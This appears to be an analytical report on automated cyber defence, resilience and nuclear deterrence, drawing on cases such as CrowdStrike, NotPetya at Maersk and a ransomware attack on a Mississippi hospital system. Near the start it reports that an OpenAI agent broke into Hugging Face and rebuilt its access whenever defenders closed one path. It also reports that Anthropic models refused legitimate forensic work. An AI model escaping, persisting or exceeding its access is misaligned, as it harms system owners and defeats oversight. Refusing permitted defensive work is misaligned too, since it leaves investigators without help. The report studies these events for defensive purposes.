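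The tools connected the signals but seem at first to have failed to alert the staff on call, according to Tech Trenches' newsletter article *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is consistent with this, since its listed improvements include paging someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week.

The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and rebuilt its access by another path whenever defenders closed one, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. To remove it, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let it in, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. The company credits AI with detection and analysis, but doesn't describe any of these steps as automatic.

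Reports disagree about how long Hugging Face took to contain the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, whereas Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July. The later date may refer to the end of the clean-up or to the day of the announcement.

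The pace of the attack suggests that people could have kept up. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of which failed. That is roughly 160 an hour, about a tenth of the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike estimates for AI attackers. The agent's advantage was that it kept working through a weekend, but an engineer woken on the Saturday could have begun disconnecting systems before most of the intrusion took place.

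Automation helped most with the investigation. Hugging Face had AI agents read the whole record of the attack, work out which passwords the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the evidence was full of the agents' own monologues and test code that looked like malicious software, so an investigator that took everything at face value would have been misled. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that logs that show no large theft of data don't prove that nothing left the network.

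The investigation was also delayed because Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which Hugging Face tried first, refused much of the work. The records contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.ai that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving its network. It now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. SANS agrees, and warns that a procedure for requesting an exception is no substitute.

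OpenAI was late to learn of its own part in the attack. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. Under the decision rule for false alarms, automating this pause is easy to justify because a mistaken pause only delays a test.

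### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, file or server that no employee has any reason to use. If somebody uses it, an intruder is probably in the network. Decoys therefore largely avoid the problem that made 99 out of 100 alarms false in the last section's example.

Suppose again that one check in every 100,000 coincides with a real attack. Employees touch a decoy by mistake in one check in a million, and the decoy catches 78.5% of attackers. A million checks would then include 10 attacks and produce about 7.9 true alarms and one false alarm, so an alarm is about 89% likely to be real. An alarm that reliable can justify automatically isolating a server, not just a laptop.

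Horizon3 tested 21 AI models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published the results in June 2026. The Straits Times reports that the models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, and that some models did so more than 90% of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, thinks this is because the models learned about hacking from public reports, where a file of passwords is always worth opening, and their training covered much less about what a real company's network looks like from the inside.

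Horizon3 is a security vendor, and the gap depends on how experienced the human hackers were and how well the decoys blended in. The gap could also shrink quickly, because an attacker can tell an agent to distrust passwords that are too easy to find, and future models may learn to recognise common decoys. Antani himself says a capable attacker may see through decoys, and he also recommends patching and access limits.

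A network can contain many decoys, and using several would help against human intruders too. If each of five decoys had an independent 37% chance of catching an intruder, at least one would do so 90% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who recognises one decoy will look more carefully at the rest.

Decoys also work best while an intruder is exploring, because the more it has to search for its next step, the more chances it has to pick up a fake password. Current AI models seem weaker at this stage than at breaking in. The Singapore company Ensign InfoSecurity tested 10 leading models and found that all could break into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently.

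### Guns that fire by themselves

Armed forces accepted automatic defence long before companies did, for the one narrow task of stopping a projectile in its last seconds of flight. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, fires 75 rounds a second and is effective to about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 5 seconds.

Once a sailor has switched Phalanx to automatic, its radar searches for approaching objects. A computer checks each object's speed and course to see whether it threatens the ship. If it does, the gun fires while the radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until they hit. Phalanx then stops firing and searches for the next target. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

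A land version protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in the air if they miss, so they don't fall on nearby houses. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, and in that time Trophy has to detect the grenade, work out whether it will hit and fire a spray of pellets at it.

These systems are easier to trust than most automated weapons because their task is narrow. Little except a weapon flies straight at a warship, low and fast, from a kilometre away, so firing requires no judgement about anyone's intentions. The gun's short range limits whom it can hit by mistake, whereas a Patriot battery covers a large area of sky that friendly aircraft also use. A false alarm at sea usually wastes some ammunition, while a missile that gets through can kill dozens. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit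 the frigate USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was on standby, and killed 37 of the crew.

Accidents still happen when something unexpected enters the small area the gun covers. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. An investigation found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear. People therefore have to make the important decision beforehand, when choosing where and when to switch the system on. A tank crew faces a similar decision when its own infantry are walking alongside.

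Automated defences against missiles may also have to deal with small drones, which fly much more slowly and are harder to distinguish from birds or hobbyists' toys. An attacker might also use cheap drones to exhaust a gun's ammunition before sending a missile. The Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for some 20 seconds of firing.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

A security company can make the same mistake on millions of machines, whereas a ship's gun can make one only within its range. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour for its security program to detect. The file referred to a 21st item of data, but the program supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the missing item, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

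CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers but including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The Slammer worm had infected about 75,000 machines. The insurance analysts Parametrix put the direct loss from the CrowdStrike crashes to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

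Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that already had it. Most of them crashed during every startup, before they could download the corrected version, so technicians had to go to them one by one and delete the file by hand. This took days, although the release had taken only minutes. In the table of steps above, a patch is easy to undo only if the machine still starts, and most of these machines couldn't finish starting.

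CrowdStrike sent such files everywhere at once because a new attack can reach any customer at any time. But that left no time to notice the error. If the company had spread the release evenly over 24 hours and still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, the file would have reached about 5% of the machines, or some 460,000.

A staged release works better than just slowing down. The company first sends an update to a small group of machines and checks that they keep reporting in. If they stop reporting, the release stops automatically, as a circuit breaker stops trading. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike already tested new versions of its program in stages and let customers choose to receive them later, but it didn't extend either precaution to these smaller files until after the outage.

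Staging leaves most customers without the new protection for longer, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash all 8.5 million machines. Sending updates everywhere at once then crashes an average of 850 machines per update, and testing on 1% first reduces this to 8.5. Staging is worth it unless the delay lets attackers into more than about 840 machines per update. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, the limit falls to 84. These figures are invented, apart from the 8.5 million. A company might therefore stage routine updates over several hours and an urgent one over 20 minutes, but it should never skip the first test group.

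The method also works only if the fault appears early. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and the code lay dormant for up to two weeks. Anyone monitoring a first group of computers for an hour would have seen nothing wrong.

### Using a defence against its owner

The decision rule for false alarms treats them as accidents that happen at a steady rate. But an attacker who knows what triggers a defence can cause as many false alarms as he likes, and so make the owner's software do the damage.

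Many websites lock an account after five wrong passwords, to stop criminals from guessing. Anyone who knows a user's name can therefore lock that user out by guessing wrongly on purpose. An attacker who does this to a whole company can lock out all its staff, including the security team. Software that blocks any address sending hostile traffic may block a supplier if an attacker forges the supplier's address. Some defenders plant fake passwords as decoys and automatically disconnect any computer that uses one. An attacker who recognises a decoy can use it from an innocent employee's computer to get that computer disconnected.

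A defender can limit the harm each automatic action can do. A website can make the user wait longer after each wrong password instead of locking the account, which slows a guesser down but lets the owner back in. A company can list the services that software may never disconnect, such as its phone system and the security team's own machines. Before software takes a more disruptive action, the company can require a second signal that the attacker would find hard to fake.

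A company can also limit how many actions its software takes. If the software may isolate at most 20 of the company's 1,000 laptops in an hour, an attacker who triggers false alarms can stop only 2% of the staff from working in that hour. But the attacker could use up the limit by setting off alarms on 20 laptops, then encrypt the other 980. Reaching the limit should therefore alert an on-call engineer, and the company can reserve part of the limit for its most important machines.

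People can be provoked into the same mistake. In May 2021 criminals put ransomware on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on America's east coast. They hadn't reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial's managers couldn't be sure of that, and they had no quick way to confirm that the pipeline was safe to run while the office computers were down. They had little choice but to shut it. It stayed shut for five days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across several states. The $4.4 million ransom was small compared with this disruption.

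## How can resilience reduce the need for speed?

If Colonial Pipeline's managers had tested beforehand whether the pipeline could run safely without the office computers, they might have kept pumping while they investigated the attack. Resilience gives defenders time, because those who can't lose everything at once can wait for better information before responding.

### Sealed segments

Suppose an attacker's program takes over 200 machines a minute in a company network of 10,000. If the defenders take 30 minutes to contain it, they lose 6,000 machines. If they take 5 minutes, they lose 1,000. Now suppose the company has divided its network into 20 sealed segments of 500 machines each. The program fills one segment in two and a half minutes and can't spread any further, so the company loses 500 machines even if containment still takes 30 minutes. Without the segments, the defenders would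 have to contain the program within two and a half minutes to do as well. (All these numbers are invented.)

After those two and a half minutes, the defenders lose no more machines by waiting, so they can find out how the attacker got in before they decide what to disconnect.

This works only if the seals between segments hold. They can fail if an administrator uses the same password in every segment, or if one server sends updates to all of them. The last column of the table assumes that the seals fail completely in one attack out of ten.

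| Time to contain | Machines lost, no segments | Machines lost, seals always hold | Average loss, seals fail one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6,000 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 500 | 550 |

A slow company with imperfect seals loses about as many machines on average as a fast company with no seals. But the slow company would still lose 6,000 machines in one attack out of ten, so a company that couldn't survive such a loss needs faster containment as well.

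The damage also depends on which segment the attacker reaches. If the lost segment contains the only server that checks passwords, the other 9,500 machines will keep running, but people may be unable to log in to them.

### Maersk and the server in Lagos

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost all its servers of that kind on 27 June 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread beyond Ukraine. The malware came through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies doing business in Ukraine used for their taxes, and entered Maersk's network at an office in Odessa.

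Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019) reports Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of security a year after the attack, as saying that NotPetya did most of its damage within seven minutes. In The Daily Swig's account of the same talk, *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, the network was crippled in seven minutes and most of the damage was done within an hour. Adam Banks, the security chief at the time, ordered the whole network shut down, which he says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) took six to eight hours. Even if he had given the order instantly, the shutdown would have finished at least five hours after most of the damage was done. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

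NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops and more than 1,000 applications at Maersk, and knocked out printing, file sharing and the office phones. The worst loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to what. Maersk's backup copies of it were online, so NotPetya wiped them too. The mainframes and data storage survived, so Maersk still had backups of other data, but the index to those backups was on an infected server.

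One copy of Maersk's Active Directory survived because a power cut had switched off the server in Lagos that held it. Maersk flew the copy to Copenhagen and used it to rebuild the network. Banks thinks this saved as much as four weeks.

Restoring Active Directory still took nine days. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, says in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Another 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM came to help. Even so, Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online.

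In the meantime Maersk didn't know what was in its containers. Staff checked them by hand, worrying most about medicines that would spoil, and organised themselves through WhatsApp on their own phones. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* reports that the attack affected 17 port terminals, some of which had to find space for stranded containers. Snabe put the drop in volume at only 20%, according to Supply Chain Dive, though some of the remaining 80% must already have been at sea.

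Maersk's annual report gives a loss of $250–300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Banks gives a figure of $700 million, which excludes lost revenue.

Maersk had plenty of copies of Active Directory, but all except one were running on the network that NotPetya was destroying. The remaining copy survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Backups, like the pairs of detectors discussed earlier, help only if one event can't make them all fail. Keeping a copy on a disconnected disk in a locked cupboard would have protected it without relying on an accident.

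Powell argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* that an ordinary company will not stop a state's cyber weapon, so it has to be able to manage the attack. He recommends offline backups and says companies should aim to restore Active Directory within 24 hours. His argument favours his own company, Maersk, which failed to stop NotPetya, but he also concedes that Maersk could have contained it better.

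### Nine days on paper

Early on 19 February 2026, staff at the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC), which runs seven hospitals and 35 clinics, discovered a ransomware attack. Managers quickly shut down the entire network to contain it. Staff on the wards switched from computers to binders and paper charts, according to a letter from UMMC's vice chancellor, LouAnn Woodward (UMMC, 2026).

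UMMC's doctors regularly practise working without computers, and its emergency rooms stayed open (Lyngaas, 2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*). The shutdown was probably an easier decision because UMMC, unlike Colonial, could disconnect everything and keep its most urgent work going.

The attack also affected the network that coordinates hospital transfers across the state. The HIPAA Journal's *UMMC Shuts Clinics While it Grapples with Ransomware Attack* reports that this network had backup arrangements and kept sending patients to hospitals.

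Working on paper couldn't keep every service running. UMMC closed all 35 clinics, which provide cancer treatment among other services, and took several days to start seeing their most urgent patients again. The Winona Times' *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack* reports that staff worked on paper for nine days, without Wi-Fi or phone lines, and that the hospitals delayed about 650 operations. February's revenue was $34.2 million below the expected $194.1 million, though managers expected to recover some of the shortfall once staff had entered the paper bills and surgeons had caught up on delayed operations.

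The clinics reopened on 2 March. Woodward (2026), in *Cyberattack Update*, wrote that such a recovery takes weeks or months at some institutions, and credited UMMC's existing security measures. In 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center went without its electronic records for 28 days after an attack that cost it about $65 million. UMMC describes its hospital care during the attack as safe, but it gave no figures for how patients fared.

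Officials told Dilworth (2026, *No ransoms paid in cyberattacks on UMMC and IHL, officials say*) that UMMC paid no ransom. A hospital that can treat patients using paper records is under less pressure to pay quickly.

Romania also relied on paper in February 2024. Officials disconnected more than 100 hospitals from the internet to stop a cyberattack from spreading, and investigators later found that it had infected 26 of them, according to Business Today's *No screens, no systems*. At least 74 hospitals were therefore disconnected only as a precaution. This was easier to justify because doctors could register patients in spreadsheets and get test results on paper. Most hospitals were working almost normally within five days, and the government refused to pay the €160,000 ransom.

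### Riding out a nuclear attack

A nuclear state that keeps all its missiles in known silos has the same problem as a company with an unsegmented network. If its leaders wait until an attacker's warheads land, they may have nothing left to retaliate with. They can avoid this by launching on warning, but the warning may be false, and in the earlier example leaders had 15 minutes to decide.

Alternatively, a state can ride out the attack, find out what happened and who was responsible, and then decide how to respond. To do this it needs a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate.

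Submarines are the usual way to keep a nuclear force that can survive a first strike, because an attacker can't target a submarine without knowing where it is. Britain has had at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Dispersing missiles on land also helps. If silos are several kilometres apart, an attacker needs at least one warhead for each, and a missile on a truck can move before the warhead arrives.

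The surviving forces also need orders. Governments build command posts deep underground and keep aircraft that can take over if those posts fail. Some American aircraft trail an antenna several kilometres long to send messages to submerged submarines. Each British missile submarine also carries a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, a form of pre-delegation in case every link fails.

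Under the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, the strike in the example was justified only if the alarm was at least 50% likely to be real. If most of the state's forces would survive an attack anyway, launching early might avoid a loss of only 50 instead of 500, and the alarm would have to be at least 500 ÷ 550, or 91%, likely to be real. The leaders can also wait to see whether there are explosions, which would show whether the alarm was real.

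A state that can ride out an attack can still retaliate, but this doesn't protect its population. Launching early would protect people only if it destroyed enemy missiles that were still on the ground. A secure second-strike force also doesn't guarantee that a state will wait to launch. The United States and Russia both have missile submarines, but they still keep the option of launching their silo-based missiles on warning.

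### Who would automate a launch?

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states are less likely to automate in dangerous ways if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. Automation might help a state detect an attack sooner or keep weapons on patrol for longer, but it can also fail in new ways. A state that expects its forces to survive gains little from the extra speed and has less reason to accept that risk, while a state that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may think the risk worth taking.

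Horowitz suggests this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in central parts of the nuclear system. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted. But he also says there is too little evidence to test any claim about AI and nuclear stability, so these examples only illustrate the argument.

Russia doesn't fit the argument neatly. It has a large and varied arsenal, but it has also shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a long-range underwater drone. Horowitz says this is because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike isn't enough to predict what a state will do.

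A state that is confident its weapons will survive an attack may still fear losing its leaders. The Soviet Union already had missile submarines when it built Perimeter to guard against that loss. Horowitz adds that authoritarian rulers may want automation because they don't trust their officers to obey a launch order. More submarines would not remove that motive.

### Can better sensors find the hidden forces?

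Horowitz's argument also depends on hidden forces staying hidden. Drones could watch for missile trucks, and software could combine the drones' pictures with satellite images and radio intercepts quickly enough to follow the trucks almost continuously. An enemy could also detect submarines by placing sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

An example with invented numbers shows what an attacker would gain by striking faster. A satellite detects a missile truck, and a warhead reaches the spot 30 minutes later. At 40 km an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km. If a warhead destroys any truck within 5 km of the explosion, the attacker needs more than 16 warheads to cover that area. If better sensors and closer missiles cut the delay to 10 minutes, the truck can be at most 6.7 km away, and four warheads are enough. Against 50 trucks, the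 attacker would need 200 warheads instead of more than 800.

But the attacker has to find nearly all the trucks at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each one, and these chances are independent, it has only an 8% chance of destroying all 50. On average two or three would survive, and each could destroy a city. Horowitz also points out that after an attacker finds a launcher, it still has to send the location to a weapon and get the weapon to the launcher, which may have moved by then.

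He is also doubtful about tracking submarines. Underwater drones are too small to carry much power, water makes it hard for them to report what they find, and covering even a known passage would take a great many sensors. Better software may get more out of a faint signal, but it doesn't remove these limits. The US Navy tracked some noisy Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, but there is no public evidence that any navy can continuously follow today's quietest ones.

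The clearest recent loss of nuclear-capable forces involved aircraft parked in the open. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 military aircraft, including long-range bombers, and destroyed about 10. The attack showed that such aircraft can be reached cheaply, far from any front line. It provides little evidence about submarines, because bombers on an airfield are the easiest part of a nuclear force to find.

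The evidence from India and Pakistan is weaker. In *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026), the security researcher Saima Afzal writes that drones allowed near-real-time monitoring of cross-border movements during the May 2025 crisis, and that at least once, rapid detection sped up alerts and left less time for deliberation. This happened along the border in a conventional conflict, and Afzal doesn't claim that either side located the other's nuclear forces.

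For now, the evidence suggests that better sensors threaten trucks and aircraft more than submarines. But a government may not know what its rival can see, and if it wrongly believes its submarines have become visible, it may still move to launch on warning. Horowitz acknowledges that the danger to second-strike forces would grow if AI and related technologies improved faster than most experts expect.

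### What resilience costs

Resilience requires spare equipment that is not needed on most days. Britain operates four missile submarines to be sure of having one at sea. A company faces a similar choice about standby systems. Suppose a company like Maersk expects an attack like NotPetya once every 20 years, and a standby system would halve the loss. If the loss is $300 million, the system is worth up to $7.5 million a year. If the loss is $700 million, as Banks says, it is worth up to $17.5 million a year.

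Segments also slow down ordinary work. If 10,000 employees each lose two minutes a day to extra logins and access requests, the company loses about 333 hours a day, the working time of more than 40 people. Some employees will look for shortcuts. An engineer tired of asking for access may open a permanent connection between two segments, so that they are no longer isolated from each other.

Manual skills fade as the technology improves. Some of UMMC's staff had never used paper charts before the attack, and Woodward described "a steep learning curve". Some Romanian doctors said they coped partly because their hospitals had only recently gone digital and staff remembered the older methods. A hospital that has been digital for 20 years can't rely on those memories, so it has to hold drills, which take staff away from patients.

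Going back to normal takes work too. Romanian staff spent weeks copying paper records into the computers, and the hospitals lost some data permanently.

Resilience helps least when nobody can undo the first loss. In March 2026 a ransomware group called Medusa claimed responsibility for the Mississippi attack and demanded payment not to publish stolen data, according to Mississippi Today. UMMC's spokeswoman didn't answer the outlet's question about whether the attackers had taken patient data. If they had, paper charts could keep the wards open but couldn't make the records private again. In the segmentation example, losing 500 machines could be worse than losing 6,000 if the 500 include the customer database.

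The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends building resilience against AI-related threats but says resilience shouldn't excuse preventable risks. Preventive measures against data theft include patching software flaws before attackers use them, encrypting records and storing the keys elsewhere. A hospital can also delete records that it no longer needs and isn't legally required to keep, so that an intruder finds less to steal.

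## Does deterrence still work when machines can act first?

A hospital that deletes its old records leaves less to steal, so some criminals will pick another victim. This is a mild case of deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail or to gain little. Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to punish the attacker afterwards, even if the attack succeeds. Both kinds require someone on the other side to weigh the likely consequences before acting.

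### What speed does to a threat

A simple model of the attacker's choice is that attacking makes sense when:

*chance of success × gain > chance of punishment × cost of punishment*

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 200 to punishment. The expected gain of 50 exceeds the expected loss of 40, so the attacker goes ahead. A better defence that cuts the chance of success to 30% would deter the attack by reducing the expected gain to 30. Better detective work that raises the chance of punishment to 30% would also deter it, by raising the expected loss to 60.

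Automation can worsen both sides of this sum for the defender. If the attack finishes before anyone responds, its chance of success might rise to 80%. If cheap software agents hide who sent them, the chance of punishment might fall to 10%. The attacker now compares an expected gain of 80 with an expected loss of 20, and punishment would have to become four times as likely to make the two equal.

A state can't punish an attacker it hasn't identified, and identifying one takes longer than the attack. Even OpenAI learned of its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. A state that retaliated within the first hour of a similar attack would be guessing whom to hit.

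Punishment doesn't have to be quick to deter. A state that can still retaliate a month after an attack can use that month to find out who attacked it, and an attacker who expects to be caught eventually has reason to hold back. Speed does more damage to the signals and pauses that let two governments avoid a fight. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on a Monday evening, and it took effect on the Wednesday morning, which gave Soviet ships time to receive new orders and turn back. An automated blockade that fired on the first ship to cross a line would have made the same threat, but it could have started a war if a captain hadn't yet heard about it.

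Deterrence by denial works better against fast attacks because the defender doesn't have to identify the attacker or negotiate with them. Its weakness is that a defence deters only attackers who know about it. An army can parade its air-defence missiles, but a company that publishes the details of its network defences helps intruders get round them.

### The fear of striking second

The American economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace can end up attacking each other. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each has more reason to fear this if he knows the other is afraid. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

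The table gives invented results for two states, with A's result first in each pair.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −10 | −6, −6 |

A does better to wait if it is sure that B will wait (0 against −2), and to strike if it is sure that B will strike (−6 against −10). So the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If *q* is the probability that B strikes, waiting gives A an average of −10*q*, and striking gives −2(1 − *q*) − 6*q*. Striking is better when *q* is above one third.

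Now suppose faster weapons destroy more of the victim's forces before it can use them, so a state that strikes first loses 0.5 instead of 2. The threshold falls from 33% to 11%.

A might think there is a 5% chance that B has already decided to attack and a further 10% chance that B will strike only because it fears A. The total is 15%, so A waits with the slower weapons and strikes with the faster ones. B reasons the same way, and both end up with −6 although neither wanted a war.

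If striking first brought a gain of 1 instead of a loss, A would do better to strike no matter what it expected B to do, and no reassurance from B could change that. If both sides had a secure second strike, the first striker would lose nearly as much as its victim, so it would gain almost nothing by going first.

Speed weakens deterrence by increasing the advantage of acting first and by leaving one side no time to telephone the other.

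### Removing the choice

Nuclear retaliation can't undo an attack and may bring a second, worse one. A rival may therefore expect the victim's leader to hold back. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would sacrifice New York to avenge Paris.

Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can't swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that automated retaliation works the same way. Passing launch authority to officers or keeping missiles on high alert also makes a threat more believable, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer fires when its programmed conditions are met, even if the result will be disastrous for the country that built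 it.

An automated retaliation system deters a rival only if the rival knows it exists and believes it is switched on. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, which made it a poor threat, though it may have helped calm Soviet leaders. Leaders must also be unable to stop the system, or the rival will count on them to do so. But an off switch is the best protection against a false alarm, so removing it makes the threat more believable but also makes a mistake harder to correct.

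A state may not need so much certainty. Suppose a rival would gain 5 from seizing an island and lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. Any chance of retaliation above 0.5% is enough to deter it. A human leader who might lose his temper could pose that much risk.

The case for automation is stronger if an attack might leave nobody alive to retaliate. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this argument in 2019, writing that the United States may need an automated response system of its own. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond.

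### Asking the public and MPs

Nobody has used an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that it was 2030 and Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In later versions, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In some of these he kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

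The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 of whom read each nuclear threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who each read both threats in random order.

The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat under Putin's control.

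| Sample | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1%, against 38.5%) | Lower: support about 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2%, against 26.3%) |

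Making the nuclear threat explicit mattered in all three experiments. In the first, 35% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45%. But everyone read the vague version first, so part of the change may come from reading a second, more frightening story. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because the researchers assigned or ordered the two explicit threats at random.

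Automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line, even though they didn't think it made a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that giving in to a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

These effects are modest, even though the conditions favoured the threat. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to judge that for itself, and a bluff would look much the same from outside. The MPs were also answering a survey, without allies contacting them as they decided.

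A further danger is that automated retaliation, if it makes threats more believable, does so for aggressors as well as defenders. In the scenario, Putin uses the threat to protect a conquest. The threat also has a drawback for whoever makes it, since explicit nuclear threats in the first two experiments made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend that any state build such a system.

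### Automating the signal instead

A state could also automate how it communicates its resolve and leave the decision to fight to people. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. In the model, a defender holds some territory and a challenger is deciding whether to attack. Only the defender knows whether it cares enough to fight, and a defender that would back down has every reason to claim it would fight.

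A state can make its threats more believable by spending money before any attack, for example on large military exercises. The paper calls this "burning money". A state can also "burn bridges" by making it damaging to back down later, for example by staking its leader's reputation on a public promise.

In the paper's example of burning money, the territory is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. War costs the defender 1.5, and the defender wins 60% of the time. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the resolved defender and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the unresolved one, so the unresolved defender will give in if attacked. Convincing the challenger that the defender would fight has a 40% chance of preventing an attack. An unresolved defender would pay up to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for that chance, so a resolved one must burn at least 0.32 to show that it isn't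 bluffing.

Now suppose the defender sets a rule before it knows how much it will care, and can't break it later. Under this rule, it holds an exercise costing 0.1 if it turns out to be resolved, and does nothing otherwise. An unresolved defender can no longer imitate a resolved one, so the cheap exercise is as convincing as the expensive one.

If the defender will probably be resolved, it can reduce its losses further by reversing the rule and holding the exercise only when it is unresolved, so that doing nothing signals strength. With an 80% chance of being resolved, its average loss is at least 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26 without a rule, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with the first rule, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 with the reversed rule.

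Neither rule changes the chance of war compared with ordinary burning money, because the challenger learns the same thing in each case. Burning bridges can serve the defender better if the penalty for backing down is high enough, but it may lock an unresolved defender into a war it would rather avoid. If the penalty is too low, weak defenders bluff, challengers test them, and some challengers meet a defender that fights. Sawada and colleagues find that, when the penalty is too low, a rule for burning money gives the defender a better result with less risk of war.

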